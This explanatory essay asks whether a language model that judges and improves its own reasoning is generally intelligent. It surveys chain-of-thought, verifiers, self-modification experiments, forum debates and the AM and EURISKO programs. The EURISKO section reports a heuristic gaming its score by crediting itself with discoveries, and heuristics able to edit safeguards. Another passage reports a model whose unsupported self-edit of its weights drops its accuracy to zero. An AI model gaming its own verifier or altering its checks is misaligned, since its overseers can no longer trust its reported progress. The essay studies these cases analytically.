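# Does a model that judges and improves its own reasoning already have general intelligence?

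## What the claim says and the terms it uses

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across very different domains, including new ones. A machine that has it is called an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out their reasoning, check it and change it, and some also propose changes to how they work. Some researchers hold that a model that can do all this already has general intelligence. Others reply that the ability is too easy to achieve, too narrow or too dependent on outside feedback to count.

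In an invented example, someone asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5. The model plans to add the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5. It writes 323 plus 200, rereads the line, and corrects 323 to 333, which changes the total from 523 to 533. It then tries the same method on the numbers from 1 to 15. Adding gives 5 plus 3, or 8, but counting by hand gives 7, because 15 is a multiple of both. The model therefore changes its method, subtracting the 66 numbers that are multiples of both, and answers 467. It ends with a note telling its developers that it tends to count overlapping groups twice and that its next round of training should include more problems of this type.

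The claim is that a model that judges and improves its own reasoning has general intelligence, because people master any subject by finding methods, judging them and keeping the ones that work, and a machine that can do the same lacks nothing essential. In a 2023 comment on the LessWrong forum post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a participant suggested that humans are "universal" because they can "think about new problem solving strategies", judge how good these are and adopt the ones that succeed. The participant then asked whether a language model that did this in writing would be an AGI, but conceded that people get most of their strategies from long trial and error and from copying what worked for others. The human process is therefore slower and more social than it first sounds.

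General intelligence differs from intelligence as such in its breadth. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals", which a chess program has. Researchers still disagree about how demanding the standard for general intelligence should be, including how much breadth is enough. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, stated in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

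### What a language model is, and when it changes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a model has billions of weights. The model writes everything by computing which word or part of a word is likely to come next in a text, adding one, and repeating the process with the longer text.

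Training sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers pre-train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the network for weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Post-training then refines the model. One common technique rewards it for correct answers in areas where a program can check them, such as mathematics and computer code.

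When a person asks the finished model a question, its weights produce the answer but do not change. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as "trained once and frozen". The model in the opening case has therefore learned about overlapping groups only in a limited sense. Its discovery is recorded in the text of the conversation, which it can reread, but in a new conversation it may count 15 twice again. Some systems do update their weights during use, which researchers call test-time training, but ordinary chatbots do not.

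### Chain-of-thought, search, verifiers and scaffolds

Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer and can then read back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. One model immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, and then has to explain away sugar being white. The other is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain-of-thought before it answers. It goes through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them, and settles on coffee. Each step it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next, so it can build on earlier steps and check them for flaws.

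Search means producing several candidate steps or answers, scoring them, and continuing from the best. The riddle-solving model did something similar informally within a single text, while a search program keeps separate drafts and gives each an explicit score. For the counting problem, the program might start one attempt that adds the groups, one that lists every number and one that subtracts the overlap, then continue with whichever scored highest.

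The scores come from a verifier, which is whatever checks an answer: a person, a test suite, a proof checker, another model or the model itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks verifiers by how far they can be trusted, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. It reports that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with more trustworthy verifiers. In the opening case the model checked its own answer, which is self-evaluation. The check was still fairly good, because counting to 15 by hand could show that the method was wrong, and it did. A short program that ran through all 1,000 numbers would have provided outside feedback.

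The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and repeated calls. Its parts are mundane. In the system that *SIA* (2026) describes, they include a fixed text that frames every task, code that passes the model's requests on to the right tool, and code that extracts the final answer from the model's reply. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent (a model that pursues a goal over many steps, with tools) as a pair,

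A = (θ, Σ),

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. Outside the pair they place a temporary state, X, which holds such things as the plans and working notes of the task in hand, and which the system normally discards when the task is over.

The scaffold makes it harder to say what the model itself can do. If the model in the opening case tested its method only because a programmer had written a loop that orders it to test every method on a small example, then the programmer decided when to check. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, find that for most self-improving agents, people choose the tasks, the learning method and the measure of success in advance, and the agent runs through the loop. They judge whether an agent governs its learning by who makes the decisions while it learns. That rule is workable, though it makes the answer a matter of degree.

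### Four things that "improving its own reasoning" can mean

Researchers use many overlapping labels for self-improvement, and Chen and colleagues complain that these labels group together very different goals. A model that rereads a draft and fixes a mistake is doing something very different from an agent that rewrites its own code. The opening case includes three distinct activities and nearly includes a fourth.

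Revising an answer is the smallest of these improvements. The model corrected 323 to 333 and changed its total. This is intrinsic self-correction, because nobody told the model that anything was wrong. It kept the same faulty method, so the corrected answer was still wrong.

Changing strategy within one task requires more of the model. When it tried its method on the numbers up to 15, it was judging the method rather than a result, and what it learned could help with later problems in the same conversation. How much it would help depends on exactly what the model learned. Suppose the next question is about multiples of 4 or 6. A model that has only learned to multiply the two numbers will subtract the multiples of 24 and get the wrong answer, because 12 is already a multiple of both. A model that understands why it subtracts will correctly subtract the multiples of 12. An observer could not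 tell from the first problem alone which model had solved it.

The note to the developers is a recommended self-modification, which is a change to itself that a system proposes and that people or other software carry out. Here the model is judging how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar make the same distinction between reflection on a task and reflection on one's own learning. They compare the latter to an athlete in a new sport who assesses strengths and weaknesses, makes a training plan and notices when practising alone no longer helps. Such advice is easy to write but hard to assess. The model encountered its own error once, which is weak evidence that it "tends" to make it, and only a training run could show whether extra problems about overlapping groups would help.

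Self-modification means that a system carries out a lasting change to its own instructions, code, training data or weights. Ren and colleagues separate this from recommending a change by splitting each round of improvement into two parts. First the agent runs and produces a signal, such as a critique or a proposed edit. Then an update rule applies that signal to θ or Σ. The model in the opening case produced a signal but had no update rule. Everything it did, including writing the note, took place in the temporary state X and changed neither θ nor Σ.

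Fan and colleagues built a setting in which a model does take this step. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a limited number of trial runs of itself. The model often reached its length limit before answering; on one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times. It wrote new values into a copy of its weights, compared the edited copy with the original on the same problems, and submitted the edit or withdrew it. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions that had a final check on reserved problems. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems the model had never seen.

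The model's independence was limited because people still chose the problems, supplied the grades and built the tools. Each session also started from the original weights, so no improved version went on to make the next improvement. That step is required for recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version is better at making the next one.

A model can have the power to change itself without the judgement to do it well. A smaller model from the same family, with 9 billion weights, had the same tools and submitted an edit that its own tests did not support. Its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Conversely, a model may judge its own reasoning very well but have no access to its weights. Most models that people use lack this access.

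### Three readings of the claim

The word "is" in "such a model is generally intelligent" can have three meanings, and evidence that settles the claim under one meaning may be irrelevant under another.

Someone may mean that the ability *is* general intelligence, so that the term just means being able to devise strategies, judge them and keep the good ones. This is a claim about a concept, so the relevant evidence is conceptual argument and mathematical proof about what a system that reasons this way could compute in principle. One clear counterexample would refute it. Philosophers have had a similar debate about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who question it in writing cannot tell it from a human being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts the standard objection to treating a pass as logically sufficient for intelligence, which is based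 on an imaginary creature named Blockhead that answers everything by looking up a stored reply. It would pass the test, but most people would hesitate to call it intelligent.

AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017, improved by playing the board game Go against itself millions of times, but it could only play Go. This is a problem for the claim that a system that can improve itself has general intelligence. A defender can answer that the ability to improve has to work in any domain. That saves the claim, but it makes generality part of the ability's definition rather than a consequence of the ability.

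The claim can also mean, more modestly, that the ability is good *evidence* of general intelligence. Controlled experiments on whether models judge themselves accurately are relevant to this version, as are tests on unfamiliar tasks. In the LessWrong discussion, the participant who was asked the question suggested inventing a board game about as complex as chess, explaining the rules in text, and seeing whether the model plays as well as an average person who is also new to it. The participant put little weight on this test because it is hard to say when a game is different enough from every known game. A single success or failure cannot settle this version of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the Turing test, that many long trials with varied and skilled questioners are much stronger evidence than one short trial.

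The remaining reading is a forecast that a model able to improve its own reasoning would soon *produce* general intelligence, or something beyond it, because each round of changes would make the next easier. The statistician Irving John Good described such a runaway process in 1965, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts. The relevant evidence is measurements over time of whether gains build on one another, how quickly they do so, and how much of the work people still do. It comes mainly from experiments with self-modifying systems and reports from AI laboratories.

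The forecast could turn out true or false whether or not the model is generally intelligent today. The two LessWrong participants disagreed about this. One expected systems that meet the description to exist well before any explosive growth in research. The other held that a system able to learn entirely new domains would set off such growth unless something in its training prevented it, and accepted that a counterexample would prove this wrong.

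The readings also rely on different activities in the opening case. If the ability is general intelligence, the argument rests mainly on the change of strategy, and the note to the developers adds little. The forecast depends on lasting changes, and a recommendation can be enough if somebody acts on it.

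## The argument that judging one's own reasoning is enough

The argument comes from a short comment exchange in early 2023 beneath *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the interviewer that AGI's arrival would be "much blurrier" than people think, and that people would disagree widely about when it had happened. One commenter, a sceptic about language models, held instead that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. A second commenter asked what makes a system an AGI on that view, then compared human problem-solving with a model's chain-of-thought.

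Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have universality, meaning that given time they can come to understand and handle any domain.
2. They have it because they think up new problem-solving strategies, judge them and adopt the ones that succeed.
3. Anything else that does the same has universality too.
4. A language model can do the same in its chain-of-thought.
5. A language model that does so is therefore an AGI.

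The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Premise 3 is the weakest. A car moves because it burns fuel, but a bonfire also burns fuel and doesn't move. Similarly, judging strategies may explain human universality only together with something else that people have, such as a large stock of knowledge to draw the strategies from.

The argument also depends on what counts as doing "the same". In a loose sense, a program judges strategies if it tries three ways of sorting a list, times them and keeps the fastest, but nobody would call that program generally intelligent. If the phrase means judging strategies in any domain, about as well as people do, premise 3 is hard to deny, but premise 4 becomes a bold claim about language models that needs evidence. The argument looks easy only if one reads the phrase strictly in premise 3 and loosely in premise 4.

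The questioner was challenging the sceptic's forecast of explosive growth, not claiming that AGI had arrived. If systems that meet the sceptic's description can exist for some time without causing such growth, then reaching "AGI" in this sense is less momentous than the sceptic supposed.

To press the point, the questioner asked how the sceptic had decided that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, was not an AGI when given an open-ended goal and the ability to start copies of itself and delegate work to them. One copy might write a plan, give each step to a new copy, and ask another to find fault with the results, with written notes as their shared memory. Such a system would do everything in premise 2, at least in name. The questioner thought that someone could probably build an AGI in the sceptic's sense this way, though it would be "uneconomical".

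The sceptic replied by discussing possible tests and did not explain what text-davinci-003 lacked. The model may have been bad at finding faults in its own plans. If a copy that checks a plan misses most of its faults, errors build up as the work passes from copy to copy. Neither participant reported building the system, so the questioner's "probably" was also a guess.

### Generality as all-or-nothing

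The sceptic compared general intelligence with Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can run any computer program, given enough time and memory. A slow old computer qualifies if its memory can grow, but a pocket calculator with a fixed set of functions does not, and could never play chess however long it ran. The sceptic thought minds divide similarly. An AGI would have a complete set of cognitive features from which it could build any other ability it needed. A system just short of that would be worse in kind as well as in degree.

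*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay posted on LessWrong a few months later, defends the same view at length. It tries to explain why researchers might get only one attempt at making an AGI safe, and traces that worry to the belief that generality is all-or-nothing. The first precedent it gives is Turing-completeness, an important ability with a sharp threshold. The second is probability theory, where a few reasonable demands on how to draw conclusions from limited evidence leave only one workable set of rules.

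The author next argues that human intelligence is an ability of this kind. People can form a mental model of any mathematical object and bundle many objects into one simpler object. For example, they can treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market. The bundle follows different rules from its parts, and people learn those too. The author concludes that if mathematics can describe everything in the world, people can in principle understand everything in it, using pen and paper when their working memory runs out. Any agent in a world too large to hold in its mind would need the same ability, because it cannot know in advance what sort of object it will have to understand.

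Being able to represent any system, piece by piece and with unlimited paper, is different from understanding it well enough to act, which this argument does not establish. A clerk who follows written instructions can carry out any computation without knowing what it is for. The author accepted a version of this point in the comments and divided what a universal mind needs into two parts. The first is a way to construct descriptions of new environments, which is where Turing-completeness is relevant. The second is a planning method that can use any such description as soon as it exists. The author calls only the planning method "general intelligence".

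In an unfamiliar environment, this method would quickly produce heuristics, or rules of thumb, for doing well there, without much trial and error. The author allows that a mind could have the method but make little use of it, because it had too little computing power or its instincts kept overriding the method. Modern humans, for example, spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built cities. The all-or-nothing claim is therefore about whether a system has the method, and the system's visible abilities could still rise gradually for a while.

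### Tic-tac-toe and "vulpnftj"

The author's main example of general intelligence at work is a person who has lost all memory of tic-tac-toe. Someone explains the rules and gives the person an hour to think before playing a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. The author expects the person to win easily.

The grid has eight winning lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. The centre square lies on four of them, each corner on three and each remaining square on two. Anyone who counts the lines can see that the centre is a good place to start. With a little more thought, they can see that a player who threatens two lines at once will win, because the opponent can block only one. A person can find both heuristics this way without playing a game, even an imaginary one. The author grants that people also rehearse games in their heads, but thinks that this abstract analysis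 comes first and produces most of what they learn.

On this account, an animal learns differently. When it sees and tries a new fruit, it learns from the same experience both what the fruit is and whether to eat it. It couldn't use a concept it acquired without the experience, because the way it chooses actions can't incorporate one.

The tic-tac-toe player thinks up strategies, judges them and keeps the good ones, so the example fits premise 2. The sceptical view adds the condition that the player must be able to derive the strategies from a description alone. The questioner had said almost the reverse, that human strategies come mostly from long trial and error and imitation. In the opening example, the model discovered its double counting by trying a small case of the counting problem. On the sceptical view, it would have been a better sign of generality to see from the problem's wording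 that some numbers belong to both groups.

The tic-tac-toe example cannot show whether the person's success comes from a special algorithm or from prior knowledge, because the person has forgotten only one game. They still know what a turn is, what blocking means, how to count lines on a grid, and probably how to play several similar games. A commenter, cfoster0, made the related point that animals lack the language and shared concepts needed to be taught the rules of a game. An animal could therefore fail even if it had the same planning method as a person.

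The author gives an example of learning that falls short of general intelligence. A language model receives the statement vulpnftj = −1, followed by a request for 3 + vulpnftj, and outputs 2. The word "vulpnftj" almost certainly never served as a variable in the training data, so the model has learned something new from the prompt. The author considers this unimpressive because the model could have a ready-made routine for arithmetic, with one slot for a variable's name and another for its value, and would only need to fill the slots.

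The author suggests that language models do everything this way. The routine for solving equations sits above the one for variables, and the routine for mathematical reasoning in general sits above both. Physics, philosophy and literary analysis have similar trees. If a user asks what Genghis Khan would have thought about the meaning of life, the model combines its routines for the man, his century and philosophical talk. The results look original because the number of possible combinations is enormous, but only training creates new routines. In psychologists' terms, the model has a great deal of crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skill) and no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something new).

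The example illustrates this hypothesis about what happens inside a model but doesn't test it, because a model with real fluid intelligence would also answer 2. The author also conceded that the routines might generalise a long way. A model that has mastered a hundred board games may be able to play the next one, and the number of truly different types of problem may be limited. At the limit, filling slots would amount to general intelligence, though the author expected that route to need an impractical amount of computing power. Another commenter replied that learning from the text of a prompt is close to what fluid intelligence means, and cited research suggesting that general learning procedures arise inside language models. The author doubted that interpretation of the research, but gave a small chance, under 2%, that GPT-4 already had fluid intelligence.

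The author also cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs as a sign that the models' ideas were stale. That observation was about the models of 2023 and no longer supports the case.

### Whether the threshold is low and already behind us

The comparison with Turing-completeness can be used against the people who make it. As cfoster0 pointed out, the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours, meets it. Turing-completeness is also the last threshold that matters for ordinary computing. Beyond it, engineers improve computers by adding memory and writing better programs, not by making computation "even more general".

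Perhaps the neural networks of 1995 already had whatever generality requires, and later ones have only added scale and accumulated skill. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* objects that if a simple and general way of solving problems worked in networks that small, programmers would have discovered it by hand and would now use it everywhere. It argues that general intelligence becomes useful only on top of a complicated model of the world and a large set of heuristics, which those networks lacked.

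cfoster0 answered that simple and general methods exist but are not very good. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by considering every computable model of its surroundings. It is fully general, but switching to practical approximations of it has brought far smaller gains than other changes to AI systems. A general method of solving problems does not come with useful solutions, just as a universal computer does not come with useful programs.

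On this view, premise 3 may be true but unimportant. A language model that thinks up strategies and judges them would be general in the way that even the cheapest computer is universal. It could in principle do any task, but what it could do in practice would depend on factors that aren't in the argument.

### Knowledge and culture instead of a special algorithm

The essay's author and cfoster0 disagreed mostly about what separates people from other animals. The author's evidence for a special human ability was that people find the world intelligible. When an octopus does something clever, for example, people can always work out why it did so and how the plan succeeded. If human minds were merely good at some things, the author would expect people to find animals, and even whole parts of nature, that made no sense however long anyone studied them.

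Another commenter asked how anyone would know if such things existed, since people might fail to notice what they cannot conceive of. Cfoster0 instead replied that animals and the universe were once as incomprehensible to people as to any other species. That changed because language let people pool their observations and pass them on, and each generation built better concepts and instruments from what it inherited. The underlying ability to learn from experience, experiment and pursue goals may be much the same in other mammals.

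The author answered that language and culture depend on the special algorithm, since a mind that cannot plan with new concepts has no use for a way of sharing them. Another participant noted that no other species had developed a sophisticated culture, which suggests that some ability had to come first. Cfoster0 thought an explanation that needs only language and culture was simpler than one that also needs a hidden all-or-nothing property. The simpler explanation has the advantage for now, because nobody in the discussion could say how to detect the property apart from its supposed effects. The author eventually accepted that going further would take mathematics and experiments.

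The cultural explanation is a problem for the original argument. If people handle new domains well mainly because others have left them methods, concepts and corrections, then premise 2 is wrong about the cause, since judging strategies is only one step in using that inheritance. But language models inherit much of the same material through their training text, so a defender of the argument could say that a model which judges its own reasoning has both the stock of strategies and the means of selecting from it. On the special-algorithm view, however, a model could absorb everything people have written and still lack the algorithm needed to add to it.

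### Becoming general by degrees

Several commenters doubted that generality would arrive all at once, even if it has a threshold. One expected it to come from scaffolds built around a language model that reasons in a chain of thought, uses tools, and keeps a record of what it has done. The system could learn about a new domain by searching the web and experimenting, store what it found, and later retrain the model on the record. It would become weakly general first, then gradually more general. This resembles the setup in the questioner's challenge about text-davinci-003, with lasting memory added.

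Another participant accepted that universality might be all-or-nothing but expected the underlying skills to improve continuously. On that view, a system becomes universal once its heuristics are complex and general enough, and crossing that threshold need not involve any dramatic change. This participant thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 had already crossed it.

A third proposed an analogy from mathematics. Start with a quantity *a*, add *r* times that amount, then *r* times the last addition, and continue forever. For values of *r* between 0 and 1 the total is

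a / (1 − r),

which is 2a when *r* is 0.5, 5a when *r* is 0.8, and 10a when *r* is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1 the total has no limit. The value of *r* can rise smoothly the whole time, and there is still a point at which the outcome changes in kind. Someone could read *r* as the share of each insight that a system manages to turn into a further insight. The sum shows that gradual progress and a sharp threshold are compatible. It gives no reason to think that minds work like this, or any hint of where a particular model stands.

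### Generating thoughts and assessing them

The replies so far treat "thinks up strategies and judges them" as one ability. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, a later essay about reasoning models, treats it as two. It argues that the human brain produces thoughts with one process and assesses them with another. The first process is unconscious, and people notice only the ideas that pop into their heads. The second is deliberate, as when someone mulls over an idea and slowly realises that it is worse than it seemed. According to the essay, language models have a very good generator but no dedicated assessor.

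Chain-of-thought is then a workaround in which the generator builds on its own written steps. In principle, this is enough for any reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. But a single bad step ruins everything after it unless something catches the mistake.

The author looks at how several models handle one puzzle. The task is to number seven cards in a circle so that four cards in a row each have two neighbours that match each other, while the other three each have neighbours that differ. Making six cards 0 and the seventh something else fails, because the seventh card sits between two zeros and becomes a fifth card with matching neighbours. Alternating two numbers and changing the last card to a third number works, as in 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2.

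In April 2023 GPT-4 guessed an answer to the puzzle at once and got it wrong. After an update that June it wrote out its reasoning and was occasionally right, though it still usually failed. The later reasoning models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek checked whether their answer met the conditions and tried again if it did not. The author treats this checking and retrying as the next advance after writing out the steps. A handful of attempts at one puzzle are too few to measure anything, but they illustrate what each addition is for.

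The puzzle is also unusually well suited to a model that checks its own work, because anyone can test a proposed answer by going round the circle. The author thinks models do worse where no easy check exists, as in choosing a research direction, and even worse where progress depends on inventing a new concept. GPT-4o could write a two-sentence proof about abelian groups, a kind of algebraic structure, but only because mathematicians had already developed the powerful concepts the proof uses. People also manage very long chains of reasoning by condensing hundreds of steps into a single idea and then reasoning with that idea.

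The essay's author admits that the division into two processes is vague and that the essay does not properly justify it. It is also unclear whether a missing module matters. If a model reliably finds its own mistakes by writing more text, it is assessing its thoughts, whatever its internal structure. The useful part of the essay is its warning that a model can be brilliant at producing strategies but poor at telling which are good. Premise 4 requires it to be good at both.

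### How much the sceptics concede about chain-of-thought

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* sounds more opposed to premise 4 than its author is. A commenter asked what would follow if human thought consisted of manipulating something like language, and if language models had enough room in their working text to do the same. The author replied that some possible setting of a language model's weights would almost certainly amount to general intelligence, partly because chain-of-thought lets the model continue a process for as many steps as it needs. But the author was roughly 70% confident that current training methods, or obvious variations on them, would not find such a setting.

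The author was much surer, at over 98%, that natural language is a poor medium for thought. The author argued that people can think without an inner voice, often faster than with one, and that the voice is a translation that helps them explain themselves to others. On this view, the main thinking happens in whatever process chooses the next word. Written reasoning could still reproduce any human thought, but so could a long enough sequence of simple logic gates, and nobody would choose to think that way. The commenter objected that some people report thinking mainly in words. The author replied that even these people do the hard part without words, but the discussion offers little evidence for this beyond introspection.

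Both sides accept that a model could judge and improve its reasoning by writing it down. They disagree about whether doing so with familiar routines is enough, which brings the argument back to premise 3. The questioner thinks a slow and clumsy version of the human process still counts. The sceptics think a system has to derive good strategies efficiently for problems unlike any in its training, and that a model that selects from ready-made strategies, however well, has not started to do that.

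### Tests that could settle it

The questioner asked what observation would show that a seemingly universal system was not universal. The sceptic mainly proposed the invented board game, which would be about as complex as chess, and expected a model short of AGI to play it worse than an average person who is also new to it. If a model played as well as that person but set off no explosive growth, that would count against the sceptic's view.

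The sceptic worried that a new game might be too similar to familiar ones. A game that combines capturing pieces with surrounding territory might require only a blend of what the model knows about chess and Go. This doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to people. The average adult learning a new board game has played others, and we don't take that as proof that they are merely recombining old routines.

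A second proposal was that the model should invent a whole scientific field, without human steering, because it needed the field for some other task. The sceptic thought that success would be enough to show AGI, but that the standard was far too high because almost no human could meet it.

The discussion beneath the essay produced an intermediate test. Researchers could train a model only on what people knew up to a certain date and see whether it reproduced later discoveries. The essay's author objected that over a short period, the model might succeed merely by joining two distant facts, such as one from physics and one from biology, when no single scientist knew both. Over a long period, such as 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too. The author therefore suggested using an obscure branch of mathematics with few practical uses. Researchers would lead a model from an early date to the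 present through many small steps, using chain-of-thought. Each step would be easy, but the model could not cover the whole distance without reusing the concepts it had formed along the way.

This is the most informative of the proposals because it tests whether a model can build on its own ideas. But whoever leads the model through the steps also decides which questions are worth asking and when to move on, which is a large part of judging one's own reasoning. A fairer version would give the model the opening problems and let it make those decisions itself.

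The sceptic placed most hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers would first define general intelligence mathematically and then look for it in a model's weights, specifically for a procedure that searches for solutions to arbitrary problems. They would need the definition to know what to look for, and the sceptic did not have one.

The sceptic acknowledged that either good tools for looking inside models would settle the question, or an AGI would arrive first and do terrible harm, or models would improve gradually and the sceptic would change position only once they were inventing scientific fields. No test of behaviour was likely to persuade the sceptic before the evidence was overwhelming. The view could still be true, but it limits what a sceptic can conclude about any particular model, because someone who would not accept a model's success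 at a new game as a sign of generality cannot put much weight on its failure either.

Thane Ruthenis, a researcher whose 2025 research agenda links to the essay, made a similar argument two years later in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He expected progress to continue but thought that none of the known ways of improving models would be enough to reach AGI. His view was provisional and based on how well systems such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 had matched his expectations, and newer models have long since replaced those systems.

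*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) makes a more practical version of the complaint about ready-made routines. It describes a supply chain of companies that build environments in which models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and argues that there would be no point in preparing these skills in advance if models were about to learn on the job as people do. That doesn't follow, because a company may pay for a skill it can sell now, whatever it expects of next year's models. But the complaint does point to a problem that the 2023 argument left out, which is that a model that works out a better method in its chain-of-thought usually has to work it out again the next time, whereas a person would remember it.

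## Whether self-improvement needs, shows or produces general intelligence

A model that kept its better methods for the next task would be changing itself, and researchers have linked that ability to intelligence since the field began. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. They saw it as a result of intelligence, expecting that "a truly intelligent machine" would probably do things best described as improving itself.

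Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, later reversed the order and treated self-improvement as a source of intelligence. In an article partly reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program must have some understanding of how it solves problems and be able to recognise an improvement when it finds one. It could then work on self-improvement as it would on any other problem. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes a sentence that the reprint omits. In it, Minsky wrote that as a machine improves "both itself and its model of itself", people will begin to see everything they associate with words such as "intuition" and "intelligence".

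Minsky's view and the Dartmouth view can both be true, since a little intelligence might start a process that produces more. If Minsky was right, a program with modest abilities could become intelligent by improving itself. But if only the Dartmouth view is right, self-improvement is at most a sign of intelligence, and a weak one if unintelligent programs can improve themselves too.

Yampolskiy describes an optimiser, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If someone runs it on its own code, it might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and after a few more rounds there is nothing left to gain. Few people would take this as a sign of general intelligence. Some computer viruses also rewrite their own code, but they do it only to escape detection and don't get any better at what they do.

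### AM and EURISKO

Two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat came much closer to what Minsky had in mind. AM, which appeared in 1976, looked for new mathematical concepts. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that AM stored each concept as a short piece of code that tests whether something is an example of it. One test checked for sets whose members are all sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" to produce a new test, and therefore a new concept to investigate. It used heuristics written by Lenat to decide which changes to try and which results were interesting.

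Changing the definitions worked while they were a couple of lines long, because short programs in Lisp, the language Lenat used, often correspond to useful mathematical ideas. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page and most changes produced nothing of value. AM needed new heuristics for the fields it had opened up but had no way to find them. Lenat and Brown (1983) recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that adding heuristics as another subject for AM to explore had seemed straightforward but turned out to be much harder than expected.

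EURISKO was a program that tried to improve its own reasoning by testing and changing its heuristics. It once took a successful rule that applied only when several conditions were all met, and replaced "and" with "or". The new rule's conditions were met far more often, but the rule was useful no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. It gave these rules a limited chance of being followed, recorded how they performed, and kept two, one of which was never to replace "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions.

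EURISKO's best-known success was in a science-fiction war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet. Nobody connected with the program had ever played it. Most entrants in the 1981 US tournament brought about 20 huge ships. EURISKO won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. The organisers then changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

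Lenat did part of the judging. Each morning he read through the night's results, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40%. He also made the crucial improvement to EURISKO's design by breaking the code for each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which reduced the average piece from 60 lines to 3. The program's attempts to rewrite heuristics had been terrible until then, and only afterwards began to succeed. When it tried to change the code that controlled its own operation, the result was always a bug.

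EURISKO could also corrupt its own standard of success. One heuristic quickly scored 999 out of 1,000, and Lenat could not at first see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Because heuristics could change any safeguard in the code, Lenat eventually stopped them from editing a small part of the program. A system that judges its own improvements may raise its scores without improving its reasoning, so the system must be unable to edit at least part of the verifier.

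EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, thought up strategies, judged them and kept the good ones, and did the same with its strategies for finding strategies. It worked in eight areas, including mathematics and chip design, but it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory, and it never played Go very well. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that the automated super-mathematicians that AM had seemed to promise never appeared. These limits suggest that general intelligence requires more than judging and improving one's own strategies. Someone who thinks self-improvement shows general intelligence could reasonably reply that EURISKO's judgement was too poor to count, but then the quality and breadth of a program's judgement matter more than whether the program applies it to itself.

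### Hall on the "bootstrap fallacy"

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) asked how far one could generalise from programs like these. Many researchers had concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall asked whether there is some level of ability at which a program can keep improving itself indefinitely. He called this "universality", though the word can also mean the ability to come to understand any domain.

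Some sceptics argue from animals that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind. People may have a limit too. They learn in fixed phases, fastest in childhood, and settle into a stable understanding of the world without runaway growth in intelligence. No known mind, therefore, improves itself without limit. Hall replied that a lack of examples can mislead. No factory has ever reproduced itself, and without the example of living cells, we might conclude that self-reproduction is impossible.

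The sceptics also appealed to experience. Early AI programs that learned for themselves could do so only in an area their designers had chosen, and the more general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. AM and EURISKO came closest to being exceptions, but they too eventually stopped making progress. Hall pointed out that by the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, since every new structure increases the number of possible changes to search through. Evolution continued, so some way of keeping the search manageable must exist, whether or not programmers can copy it. The argument from experience was also based on programs whose rules people had largely written by hand, so it applies less to models that learn from enormous amounts of text.

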